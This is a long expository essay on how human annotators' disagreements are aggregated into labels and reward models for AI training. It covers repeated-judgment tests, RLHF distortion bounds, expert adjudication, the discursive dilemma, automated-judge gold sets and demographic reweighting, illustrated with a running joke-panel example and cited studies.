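Suppose many annotators each compare two jokes once and split evenly. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that very different populations could produce this result. Each annotator might prefer one joke on one occasion and the other on the next. Half might always prefer the first joke and half the second. Or nobody might have a preference, but the interface forces them to pick. The votes don't distinguish these cases, though a developer might want to average out the noise in the first, offer different users different jokes in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

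Asking each person the question twice identifies the lasting split. If half the annotators always choose one joke and half always choose the other, two randomly chosen annotators disagree half the time, but nobody changes their answer. In the other two populations, people disagree with each other half the time and also change their own answers half the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the difference between these two rates measures lasting disagreement, and that a "no preference" button distinguishes the other two populations. The proof assumes that remembering the first answer doesn't affect the second.

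In the simulations, each item had 512 ordinary forced-choice judgments. Adding up to 64 repeated pairs and an equal number of judgments that allowed "no preference" was enough to tell the cases apart reliably. At the same margins, the proven guarantee requires roughly 36,000 ordinary judgments, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 judgments that allow "no preference" for 95 percent confidence about a single item.

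Disagreement can last without being intense. An annotator who slightly prefers the gentler joke and one who finds the full joke unbearable can both choose the gentler joke every time. If the ten panelists always chose the response they rated higher, asking them repeatedly would not distinguish the two sets of ratings.

But people may waver more when they care less, and then vote shares reflect intensity. Suppose each panelist follows a personal Bradley–Terry model with their ratings as the scores. In the first set, the six who prefer A rate it only one point higher, so they pick it 73 percent of the time. The other four almost never pick it, and A's overall share falls to 44 percent. In the second set, A gets 65 percent. The vote now favors the joke with the higher mean rating in both sets.

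This works only because the model makes its own interpersonal comparison, using how consistently people choose to measure how much they care. It therefore treats a careful annotator who cares little as having stronger preferences than a distracted one who cares a lot.

### Why pooled fitting misses the average

Even if that comparison is fair, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons doesn't generally rank responses by average utility. The logistic curve flattens out, so very strong preferences count for too little. Someone with a utility gap of 4 between two responses picks their favorite 98 percent of the time, and someone with a gap of 8 picks theirs less than two percentage points more often.

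Let Δ be an annotator's utility for response y minus their utility for y′, and let Δ̄ be its average over all annotators. Shirali and colleagues approximate the share who prefer y as

P(y ≻ y′) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ · σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ)

where Var(Δ) is the variance of the gap across annotators and σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. Ordinary training leaves out the second term. When Δ̄ is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the vote back toward an even split. If everyone had a gap of 1, y would get 73 percent of the votes. If half had a gap of 2 and half had no preference, the average gap would still be 1, but y would get 69 percent. The approximation is good here and poor when people disagree sharply. With gaps of 4 and −2, the true share is 55 percent and the formula gives 32.

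Disagreement can also reverse the order of responses. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common kinds of reader rate short, medium and long summaries. The first kind gives them 0, 1 and 4, the second 4, 1 and 0, and the third 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3 percent of comparisons against each of the other two lengths, so a model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks them first.

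To see whether this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With respondents grouped by political leaning, "not at all likely" had the highest average utility, but the third of the four answers had the highest Borda count, whose ranking pooled fitting reproduces. Across 1,519 questions, changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the Borda order for 306 and the top answer for 136. Average utility doesn't depend on those frequencies. However, the researchers inferred each group's utilities from how many of its members chose each answer, so they used popularity within a group as a proxy for intensity.

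### Distortion: how much a rule can lose

Social choice theorists use distortion to measure how much average utility a voting rule can lose when it lacks information about how strongly people prefer each option. In a given population, the loss is expressed as a ratio, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the option the rule chose. The rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population that the assumptions allow.

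If the panel's first set of ratings is true, B averages 6.6 and A averages 3.6, so choosing A gives a ratio of about 1.8. If the second set is true, A averages 6.8 and B averages 2.8, so choosing B gives a ratio of about 2.4. A rule that knows only the rankings could hedge by telling the full joke 56 percent of the time and the gentler one 44 percent, which achieves 74 percent of the best average in both cases. But many other ratings fit the same rankings. If the four cared enormously about avoiding the full joke and the six hardly cared at all, the ratio from choosing A could be arbitrarily large.

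Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain finite bounds by assuming that people waver. In their basic model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user compares randomly drawn responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A parameter that is the same for everyone, written here as η, sets how decisively people choose. The number of comparisons is unlimited, but each user may supply only one. Under these assumptions, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

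(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many possible responses.

| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof uses a small minority with very strong preferences. At η = 5, suppose 2.5 percent of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but because the logistic curve flattens, it moves the vote only about 39 times as much per person. The majority has 39 times as many people, so the two groups cancel out and every response wins half its comparisons. The special response is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other, but it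 can't be identified from the votes.

If users each supply two or more comparisons, a rule could in principle use the pattern in one person's answers. The same bound still holds for every rule, including the Borda count, that gives little probability to a response that loses all its pairwise majority contests. Maximal lotteries achieve the bound exactly. The Borda count does worse, with a distortion of at least about η when η is large.

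These results leave out the penalty that keeps a trained model close to its starting point. When Gölz and colleagues limit how far the policy may move, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. Nash learning from human feedback, which is based on maximal lotteries, keeps its guarantee under the same limit. In their example, most comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the two responses that the policy has to choose between.

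*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential growth to this mismatch. In the version of RLHF they study, which caps extreme rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to η if the compared responses come from the starting model's own distribution. That is the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. Developers who collect comparisons on their current model's responses are therefore much better protected against distortion than those who reuse old data from a different model.

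Distortion measures the worst case, so it doesn't predict the loss in an ordinary dataset. It also depends on where the rating scale puts zero. Adding 10 to every rating in the first set would reduce the ratio for choosing A from 1.8 to 1.2 without changing how much anyone prefers one joke to another.

Ignoring intensity can produce a worse model even when annotators agree completely. Zhao and colleagues treat the prompts as voters and the model's possible strategies for answering as candidates. A model that can't tell in advance which prompts are hard has to use one strategy for many of them. Careful double-checking might look slightly worse on most prompts but prevent a bad answer on a few, and comparisons count each small loss and each large gain as one vote. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any training method that uses only comparisons, there are cases where the best achievable model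 is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons.

### Asking annotators for more

A second comparison from the same person can reveal a division that a single comparison can't. Suppose annotators judge two pairs, each with a sharp joke and a gentle one, and both votes split evenly. If those who picked the sharp joke in the first pair split evenly on the second, their first choice is only weak evidence of their taste. If nearly all of them pick the sharp joke again, the population is divided. Telling these cases apart requires annotator-level data, because the vote totals are the same in both.

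*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) gives a precise version of this result for a model in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to find how widely utilities vary. Two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences, and so does a single graded comparison, in which the annotator also reports how much better one response is. A developer who knows this distribution could take inequality into account.

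Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. This is compatible with the claim about average utility because they allow each kind of user to have any utilities at all, while the claim relies on the linear assumption. Under that assumption, judgments about one pair carry information about other pairs.

Shirali and colleagues use paired judgments to estimate the variance term in their formula, and use the estimate to correct DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons. With richer data, in which every type of user judges every pair, they find a method that is exact for Bradley–Terry annotators and uses only the pairs on which all types agree. If two types have gaps of 4 and −2, they agree about 13 percent of the time, and when they do, they favor the first response by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. The exponent is the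 sum of the two gaps, which the developer needs to calculate the average. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any loss function of this direct kind must discard the judgments on which types disagree to find the right policy. Annotators who never waver, like those on the joke panel, would never agree about the full joke and the gentler one, so the method would have no data on that pair.

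The researchers tested it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3-8B on real prompts and responses, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6 to 93.9 percent, and the directly trained policy's rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. To get these results, they kept drawing judgments on each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical, if the developer can identify the types.

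Halpern and colleagues describe two other sources of information. Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two can, under suitable assumptions, identify almost everything about how preferences vary across the population. The time an annotator takes to choose can also indicate intensity, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better for them. Response times take no extra effort to record, but they also depend on reading speed, the length of the responses and how the annotator is paid. A developer who used them to measure intensity would have to assume that the same delay indicates the same intensity for every annotator.

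## Adjudication

Every method so far calculates a result from the annotators' answers. With adjudication, someone looks at the disputed item and settles it. Developers use four main forms, often in combination:

- A senior expert decides.
- The annotators discuss the item until they agree, which researchers often call reconciliation.
- The item goes to a larger group, which may vote if it can't agree.
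- The developer drops the item.

It is hard to tell how common each form is. Klie and colleagues found that, among the datasets in their survey that needed to merge labels, 34 percent used majority voting, and 8 percent also brought in extra workers or experts to break ties. In 14 percent, skilled annotators went through the items and fixed each label by hand. For 46 percent, the publication didn't explain the method clearly or at all, so readers can't tell whether one person decided the hard cases. Twenty-nine publications reported filtering out items for low agreement.

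Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) combined these forms in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*. They built an answer key to test an AI system on the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists from a group of four independently answered each of the 500 questions. The two agreed on 65.2 percent, and those answers went straight into the key. A senior hematologist reviewed the disagreements. Another 28.6 percent entered the key after this review, and the researchers excluded the remaining 6.2 percent.

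The exclusions made the test easier. The researchers kept all 200 questions that required looking up a single record, but excluded about a tenth of those that required combining several.

### A deciding vote on every disputed item

At its core, that procedure accepts the two annotators' answer when they agree and asks the expert when they don't. Their shared answer stands even if the expert would have chosen differently, so the rule respects unanimity between the annotators, and the expert is not a dictator in Arrow's sense. But the expert decides the label on every contested item.

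When there are two options, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote among the two annotators and the expert, though the developer collects the expert's vote only when the annotators disagree. Unlike in ordinary majority voting, the expert has a vote on every item in the dataset, while each annotator has a vote on only some of them.

On the joke panel, six annotators prefer the full joke (A) to the gentler one (B), and four prefer B to A. Suppose the developer draws two of the ten at random for each item. Of the 45 possible pairs, 15 (33 percent) agree on A, 6 (13 percent) agree on B and 24 (53 percent) disagree. The final labels depend on how the developer handles the disagreements.

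| When the two annotators disagree | A's share of the final labels |
|---|---|
| An adjudicator who prefers A decides | 87% |
| An adjudicator who prefers B decides | 33% |
| Another panelist, drawn at random, decides | 67% |
| The developer drops the item | 71% |

The ten annotators have the same preferences in every row. Replacing one adjudicator with another moves the result by 53 percentage points, and neither result is close to the panel's 60 to 40 split.

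The effect carries over to the reward model. Suppose the adjudicator ranks the gentler joke first, the refusal (C) second and the full joke last, as the four annotators do, and the developer pools equal numbers of final labels for each pair. The full joke then wins a third of its comparisons against each of the other two responses. The refusal wins two-thirds of its comparisons with the full joke and none with the gentler one. The full joke and the refusal therefore have the same Borda score, and the reward model rates them equally, although six of the ten annotators rank the full joke first and nobody ranks the refusal first. If the adjudicator instead shares the six annotators' ranking, the full joke gets the highest score.

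Dropping contested items changes the outcome. More than half the comparisons between the full joke and each alternative disappear, while all the unanimous ones between the gentler joke and the refusal remain. A reward model fitted to the remaining data predicts that 52 percent of annotators prefer A to B, compared with 42 percent when the developer pools every judgment. The increase is just enough to move the full joke from second place to first.

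When an adjudicator decides every comparison on which annotators disagree, adding annotators can increase the adjudicator's power. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer answer A and four prefer answer B. If the developer draws three of them at random for each comparison, they disagree in 80 percent of draws, and A wins 97 percent of comparisons if the adjudicator always favors A, or 17 percent if the adjudicator always favors B. If all ten label every comparison, they always disagree, so the adjudicator decides every time. A developer who wants to limit this power can let the majority decide and use the adjudicator only to break ties.

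In the myeloma study, 143 of the 469 answers in the key (30 percent) were added after the hematologist's review. The same hematologist then examined the 115 cases in which the AI system's answer differed from the key, and judged both answers defensible in 39 and the key wrong in 11. Moll and colleagues had another oncologist reclassify 46 of the cases without seeing the hematologist's verdicts. The two agreed fairly well (kappa of 0.67), but the oncologist had also been one of the four original annotators. The review covered only cases where the system and the key differed, so it could not reveal errors that they shared.

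### Guidelines as earlier decisions

A developer can settle a dispute before any annotator sees the item by writing guidelines or a rubric (a list of criteria with instructions for applying them). Klie and colleagues warn that the wording of guidelines can introduce bias. They also describe a common fix for low agreement, merging categories that annotators have trouble telling apart. Merging removes a source of error when annotators were confused, but it also prevents them from recording any disagreement about where the line between the categories should be.

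*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organization Forum AI builds automated judges, which are AI systems that grade other models' answers. For answers about the news, Forum AI's experts wrote standards for the quality of cited sources and for political neutrality. One standard flags state-controlled outlets, such as RT and Xinhua, but not state-funded broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. Another counts supplying a one-sided argument as neutral when a user asks for one, and counts refusing to engage with the requested perspective as a failure of neutrality.

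These standards are reasonable, but people could reasonably reject them. An annotator who thinks an assistant should never argue for one political side can either follow the standard, which hides the objection, or ignore it, which makes the annotator look unreliable. High agreement among people who apply a standard therefore shows that it is clear, not that they would have chosen it. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions of neutrality are possible.

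Guidelines have an important advantage over case-by-case rulings because they treat similar items alike, and anyone who can read them can object to a particular sentence. An adjudicator who settles a thousand items without giving reasons may be applying an equally controversial rule, but critics would have to infer it from the labels.

### Voting on the criteria or on the verdict

Rubrics create their own problem when annotators vote on the criteria. Suppose three annotators correctly apply a rubric for approving jokes that are both funny and respectful.

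| | Funny? | Respectful? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jon | Yes | No | No |
| Kim | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The joke passes if the developer takes a majority vote on each criterion and then applies the rubric, but it fails by two to one if the annotators vote on the verdict. Each annotator's answers are consistent with the rubric, but the three majority decisions, taken together, contradict it.

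This is the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces it to work on courts by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986, with versions as early as 1922. In the standard example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Majorities find that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, but a majority finds the defendant not liable.

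Christian List and Philip Pettit turned the example into an impossibility theorem in 2002. Applied to the rubric, it says that no rule for combining the annotators' answers can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It treats all annotators alike.
- It decides each question from the votes on that question alone, and in the same way for every question.
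- Its answers are always complete and consistent with the rubric.

The theorem resembles Arrow's but concerns logically connected judgments rather than rankings. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) credits it with founding the field of judgment aggregation.

Developers can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. They can collect votes on the criteria and derive the verdict from them, which means approving a joke that two of three annotators would reject. They can collect votes only on the verdict, which leaves them without a collective reason for it. Or they can let one person judge everything, which guarantees consistency but no longer counts everyone's judgments equally.

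Asking an expert to settle only the annotators' disagreements can produce an inconsistent record. Suppose a rubric passes any joke that is both funny and respectful. Two annotators, Jon and Kim, agree that a joke should fail, so that verdict stands. They disagree about whether it is funny and whether it is respectful, so the adjudicator, Ines, decides both questions and answers yes to each. In the final record, the joke meets both criteria but still fails. To avoid this, the developer has to send the adjudicator the whole record whenever any part of it is in dispute.

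The dilemma can be common in large panels. If 60 percent of people find a joke funny, 60 percent find it respectful, and the two opinions are independent, only 36 percent find it both and would approve it. A large panel would then almost always approve the joke if it voted on each criterion separately and reject it if it voted on the overall verdict. Longer rubrics make the problem worse. If 90 percent of people think a response meets each of seven criteria, again independently, only 48 percent think it meets all seven. Real opinions are rarely independent, since someone who dislikes a joke may mark it down on everything. This correlation makes the conflict less frequent.

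In medical data, overall ratings can also conflict with judgments of individual sections. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Annotators rated each answer as a whole, then looked for factual errors section by section, and the researchers settled disputed sections by adjudication. Some answers had only one or two sections, all of which ended up with an error label. The most common overall rating for these answers was "fully accurate." Different people made some of these judgments, so this isn't strictly the discursive dilemma. But training on the overall ratings would reward answers that training on the section labels would penalize.

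### What experts and reasons can correct

The case for adjudication is strongest when each item has a correct answer. Suppose, as in earlier sections, that annotators are each right 84 percent of the time and make independent errors. Two of them agree on the right answer for 71 percent of items, agree on the wrong one for 3 percent, and disagree on 27 percent. If an expert who is right 95 percent of the time settles the disagreements, 96 percent of the final labels are right, compared with 93 percent for a majority vote among three annotators. Adjudication is also slightly more accurate than having the expert label everything, and it takes about a quarter as much of the expert's time.

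Discussion can also help, because one person can show another what they missed. When Nahum and colleagues rechecked factual consistency labels, two experts, both co-authors of the paper, first labeled 222 examples separately, without seeing the original labels or the models' answers. They agreed on 75.7 percent of the examples. After they discussed their disagreements, agreement rose to 93.2 percent and kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85.

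Most of the changes (69.3 percent) went from "consistent" to "inconsistent". The researchers attribute this to one expert having noticed a contradiction that the other had overlooked. This is plausible because it is easier to show someone a contradiction than to show that there is none. But the same pattern would appear if the experts tended to choose the stricter label when in doubt. Asking each expert again in private some weeks later would help distinguish persuasion from compromise.

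Adjudicators also settle many disputes in which little is at stake. In the myeloma study, 39 percent of the disagreements that entered the key involved equivalent or interchangeable answers, so choosing one did not exclude a differing view. Another 36 percent were clinically insignificant, and only 12 of the 143 were clinically significant.

A rule that sends only disagreements to an expert can't correct errors that all the annotators share. Cecil and Freedman therefore added GPT-5 as a judge and also counted a section as disputed if the model flagged an error that the annotators had not. This mattered a great deal because individual annotators had caught only about a fifth of the errors recorded in the reference labels, which included the medical experts' decisions.

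Adjudication also changed how accurate the model appeared. When the researchers used only labels on which all annotators agreed, 2 percent of the errors GPT-5 reported counted as real. When they added the medical experts' decisions, the figure was 90 percent. GPT-5 helped choose which sections the experts saw, so the second figure may be too high. Still, a developer who relied only on the unanimous labels would have concluded that the model was useless.

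### Whether adjudicators agree with one another

Good adjudicators are supposed to give the same answer as each other. Cecil and Freedman tested this by sending 834 sections, nearly all contested, to two groups of adjudicators. Medical experts relied on their training and judgment, while fact-checkers looked for published evidence. Both groups came from Prolific, an online platform that had certified their skills.

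Medical experts found errors in about 84 percent of the sections and fact-checkers in about 75 percent, so the same chatbots look about nine percentage points more accurate when fact-checkers judge them. The two groups agreed on 73.0 percent of the sections, compared with the roughly 67 percent expected by chance at those error rates.

Adjudicators of the same kind disagreed as well.

| | Sections with two adjudicators | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
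|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 114 | 81% | 80% |
| Fact-checkers | 203 | 67% | 62% |

The last column is calculated from how often each group reported an error. For about one section in five, then, the label depended on which medical expert reviewed it. These were difficult items, so the figures are a poor guide to how often experts agree on ordinary ones. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that they can't separate real disagreement from mistakes caused by fatigue or a wrong click. In either case, a single adjudicator's label is weaker evidence than readers might expect from an expert.

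Part of the gap between annotators and adjudicators came from different instructions. Under the guidelines, checking references was not part of the annotators' task, but adjudicators sometimes counted false citations and missing information as errors. An adjudicator who overrules an annotator may therefore be applying slightly different criteria. Stricter guidelines might improve consistency, but Cecil and Freedman worry that such guidelines would define accuracy too narrowly.

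### Agreement without persuasion

Adjudicators in the same study read comments from annotators and GPT-5 before making a final decision. Some medical experts who had initially seen no error then reported one. A comment may have drawn attention to a real mistake, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a convincing comment can also be wrong. Annotators had to write a comment only when they found an error, so adjudicators read the case for an error without hearing from annotators who thought the section was fine.

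Face-to-face discussion adds pressure to agree without being persuaded. A junior annotator may give way to a senior colleague who will decide whether to renew their contract, and anyone may give way near the end of a long session in order to go home. This raises the agreement rate as much as a real change of mind would, so a high rate after discussion doesn't show that annotators persuaded each other.

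Unlike votes, however, discussion can bring the intensity of annotators' preferences into the result without a rating scale. Under the first set of ratings in the previous section, the six annotators who prefer the full joke care little about it, while the other four detest it. If one person from each group discusses the jokes, the one who detests the full joke will probably hold out longer. The gentler joke would then win the contested items, as it does when the developer averages the ratings. Under the second set, the six care much more, and the full joke would win.

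But people also hold out because they are stubborn, confident or used to being obeyed. The developer sees only the final label and can't tell which of these decided it. It would help if annotators recorded their judgments before the discussion and again in private afterward, and if people of different rank worked in separate groups. The developer can also allow a discussion to end in disagreement.

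Even a perfectly fair discussion of the joke may end that way. An expert on religion can explain how believers are likely to receive it, which might change the mind of someone who had not realized how much it would hurt. If the two camps still differ once they know the facts, they disagree about values, and an expert has no special authority to settle that. The developer may still need a decision, but should describe it as a choice rather than a correction.

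### What the published label leaves out

Most datasets contain only the adjudicated labels. The EU-ADR corpus is a rare case in which outsiders could compare these with the original judgments. Three experts marked relationships between drugs, genes and diseases in each of its 300 biomedical abstracts, and the published corpus includes only relationships that at least two of them marked independently. Li, Good and Su (2015), in *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing*, obtained the individual annotations from the corpus's creators.

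For drugs and diseases, all three experts had agreed on only a small minority of the candidate annotations. At least two experts had supported 298 candidates, but 51 of these were missing from the published corpus. The researchers presume that the creators removed them in a final round of revision. Readers of the corpus could not have known about this round, or that some entries had unanimous support while others had passed by two votes to one.

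Li, Good and Su showed 60 of the sentences to online workers, ten workers per sentence, and asked what relationship each sentence stated. They measured agreement among the workers, giving more weight to those who had done well on test questions. Agreement averaged 92 percent on sentences where all three experts had agreed and 50 percent where only two had. The workers' collective answer matched the published label on all 20 unanimous sentences, but on only 23 of the other 40.

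The close votes therefore marked sentences that were hard for everyone, not just for one careless expert. In at least one case the published label also looks wrong. A sentence reported that fetal exposure to a class of sedatives "has been suggested to contribute" to cleft lips and palates. The experts labeled it as stating no relationship, while the workers called the relationship speculative. An AI system that gave the workers' answer would be marked wrong when scored against the corpus. If the corpus had included the votes, its users could have given less weight to such items.

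### Gold sets for automated judges

Adjudicated labels have become more influential as developers use AI systems to evaluate other AI systems. Developers adjust an automated judge until its verdicts match those in a gold set, a collection of items whose labels they treat as correct. The judge can then assess far more answers than experts could.

At Forum AI, a senior expert settles each disagreement in the gold set, and the team revises the labeling instructions when disagreements recur. Goldfarb and colleagues use the term "reasonable pluralism" for cases where careful experts disagree deeply. These items go to a larger group of experts, who decide by majority vote if they can't agree. The procedure distinguishes conflicts of values from unclear instructions, but still gives both kinds of item a single label.

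To test the method, two experts independently labeled about 100 to 160 items for each standard, and the researchers compared the automated judge's labels with the adjudicated ones. They measured agreement between the experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa, and set a minimum of 0.67. They measured the judge's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

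| Standard | Agreement between the two experts (alpha) | Judge against adjudicated labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The columns are not comparable, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and F1 does not. Few outlets in the test were under state control, so a judge can score well on that standard by getting the easy cases right. The judge did worst on political lean, where agreement among the experts was below the minimum.

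The researchers then asked two AI coding agents to design their own rubrics for source quality without expert guidance. The expert-guided judge agreed well with the experts on which sources were bad (kappa of 0.79), while the agents' versions scored 0.30 and 0.03. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that general ability can't replace expert guidance. The experiment shows that a judge can learn the experts' standards and that an AI agent won't arrive at them unaided. But success was measured by agreement with the experts, so the experiment can't show whether their standards are right. The paper argues that AI companies can't credibly grade their own work, and the same argument applies to Forum AI's validation of its own judges.

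An automated judge can also magnify an adjudicator's influence. Suppose a developer trains one on the joke panel's adjudicated labels, and it always gives the most likely label for each type of joke. If the adjudicator prefers the full joke, 87 percent of the labels favor that joke, but the judge favors it every time. An adjudicator who prefers the gentler joke would lead the judge to always favor that one instead. Either way, nobody could tell from the judge's verdicts that more than half the original pairs of annotators disagreed.

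Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set different targets, and that single labels hide ambiguity that may matter. They plan to label contested items as such, to test whether a model recognizes when a confident answer is unwarranted. For the joke about a religion, the gold label would then show that people disagree, and a judge that confidently picked either joke would be wrong.

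## Demographic reweighting and population coverage

Whereas adjudication gives extra influence to people the developer regards as experts, demographic reweighting gives it to annotators from groups that make up a smaller share of the panel than of the people the model serves. Such gaps are common. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research which found that most people who do small paid tasks online are young, and that women are the majority of these workers in the United States but a small minority in most other countries.

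### Weighting the joke panel

Survey researchers correct for such gaps by post-stratification, which they apply after collecting the data. For annotators, it works as follows:

1. Define the target population and divide it into groups.
2. Look up each group's share of that population, usually in a census or a large survey.
3. Divide that share by the group's share of the annotators. The result is the group's post-stratification weight.
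4. Count each annotator's judgments in proportion to the weight.

Group M makes up 80 percent of the joke panel but only half of the target population, so each member gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Group N makes up 20 percent of the panel and the other half of the population, so each member gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5.

| Annotators | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Preferred joke |
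|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, full joke first | 6 | 0.625 | 3.75 | A |
| M, gentler joke first | 2 | 0.625 | 1.25 | B |
| N, gentler joke first | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | B |

The weights add up to 10, the number of annotators, but support for the gentler joke (B) over the full joke (A) has risen from 40 to 62.5 percent, so B now wins under majority rule. To weight a reward model the same way, the developer multiplies each comparison's penalty in the loss function by the annotator's weight.

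Reweighting changes how much each group of annotators counts but not the aggregation rule, so its effect depends on the rule. Pooled comparisons put B first both before and after reweighting. Under the second set of ratings, in which six annotators love the full joke, A still has the highest mean after reweighting, but its lead over B shrinks from 4 points to 1.75.

Only some of the people who prefer the gentler joke gain influence. The two members of N go from a fifth of the total weight to half, while the two members of M who share their view go from a fifth to an eighth. Each member of N now counts four times as much as each member of M, so the developer has deliberately given up anonymity. The justification is that each member of N represents more people, which holds only if these two resemble the rest of their group.

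Majority rule with weights also still picks only one winner. The weights change which annotators lose, from four of them to the other six. Annotators representing 37.5 percent of the target population rank the full joke first. Suppose the developer fits a reward model to the weighted comparisons and trains with β = 3, from a starting model that gives the three responses equal probability. The trained model then tells the full joke less than 2 percent of the time.

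### What weighting costs in precision

Unequal weights make the result depend on fewer people. Leslie Kish, a Hungarian-American survey statistician, devised the usual measure of this loss. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted annotators that would give the same statistical precision:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is annotator i's weight. If all the weights are equal, the formula gives the actual number of annotators. On the panel, the weights sum to 10 and their squares to 8 × 0.625² + 2 × 2.5² = 15.625. The effective sample size is therefore 100 / 15.625 = 6.4. For a population that splits about evenly, the standard error of the vote share rises from about 16 percentage points to about 20.

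Kish's formula is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't show how fragile this result is. Half of the estimate depends on two people. If one of them had preferred the full joke, support for B would have dropped from 62.5 to 37.5 percent and A would have won. Without weights, one changed vote moves the result by only 10 points. Two people who agree are also poor evidence that their whole group does. If only 70 percent of N preferred the gentler joke, two members drawn at random would still both prefer it about half the time, but the population would narrowly favor the full joke, assuming that the panel is right about M.

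Statisticians sometimes cap large weights so that a few people don't make the results unstable, but this brings back some of the original imbalance and can change which response wins. If M's weight stays at 0.625, B wins with any cap above 1.25 and A wins with any cap below it.

Whether weighting is worthwhile depends on the number of annotators and how much the groups differ. Suppose support for B differs between the groups by only 12 points in the population, compared with 75 on the panel, and the pool is still 80 percent M. Ignoring the imbalance then biases the result by 3.6 points. With ten annotators, that bias is small compared with the noise, and weighting increases the typical error from about 16 points to 20. With a thousand annotators, weighting cuts the typical error from about 4 points to 2. The break-even point is around 110 annotators.

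### Choices behind a set of weights

The gentler joke wins on the weighted panel only if N makes up more than a third of the target population. Suppose N is 30 percent of the country's adults but half of the assistant's users. Weighting to the census then selects the full joke, and weighting to the user base selects the gentler one. Either choice is defensible, but weighting to current users leaves out people who stopped using the assistant because they disliked its answers, while weighting to the census counts people who will never use it. Neither method gives extra weight to the believers the joke is about.

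Weighting also assumes that the public is the right authority. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the chatbot safety judgments that Oesterling and colleagues later used to compare demographic groups. Google's in-house safety experts had labeled the same 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label 34 percent of the time. In nearly all of those cases, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. A developer who adjusted the crowd's demographic weights would still have to decide whether to follow the crowd or the experts.

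Developers must also choose which attributes to weight by. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that weights reduce bias only if the attributes correlate with the judgments. For the joke, religion is an obvious candidate, but a developer may know only the annotators' age and gender. The most relevant attribute may not appear in any census. Mokhberian and colleagues cite a study in which amateur annotators wrongly labeled content as racist or sexist more often than people with a background in feminism and anti-racism activism. National statistics don't record how many people have that background, so a developer has no target share to weight toward.

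Weighting on several attributes separately can miss gaps in their combinations. Suppose the target population is half men and half women, and half under 40 and half over, with all four combinations equally common. A panel of five younger men and five older women matches the population on both gender and age, so separate weighting would leave every weight at 1, even though the panel has no younger women or older men.

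Matching the combinations avoids this but requires many more people. Seven attributes with two categories each give 128 combinations. Aroyo and colleagues planned their main US pool around 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, with ten annotators in each. They made the groups equal in size so that they could compare them, but the pool therefore doesn't match the US population and needs weights for any claim about that population. They also limited the categories to two genders, five ethnic groups and three age groups, partly to make recruitment manageable.

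Quality control can then change the composition of the annotator pool. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 annotators for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. By their published counts, they removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. The removals may all have been justified, but a developer who calculates weights before such a filter will have the wrong weights for the annotators who remain.

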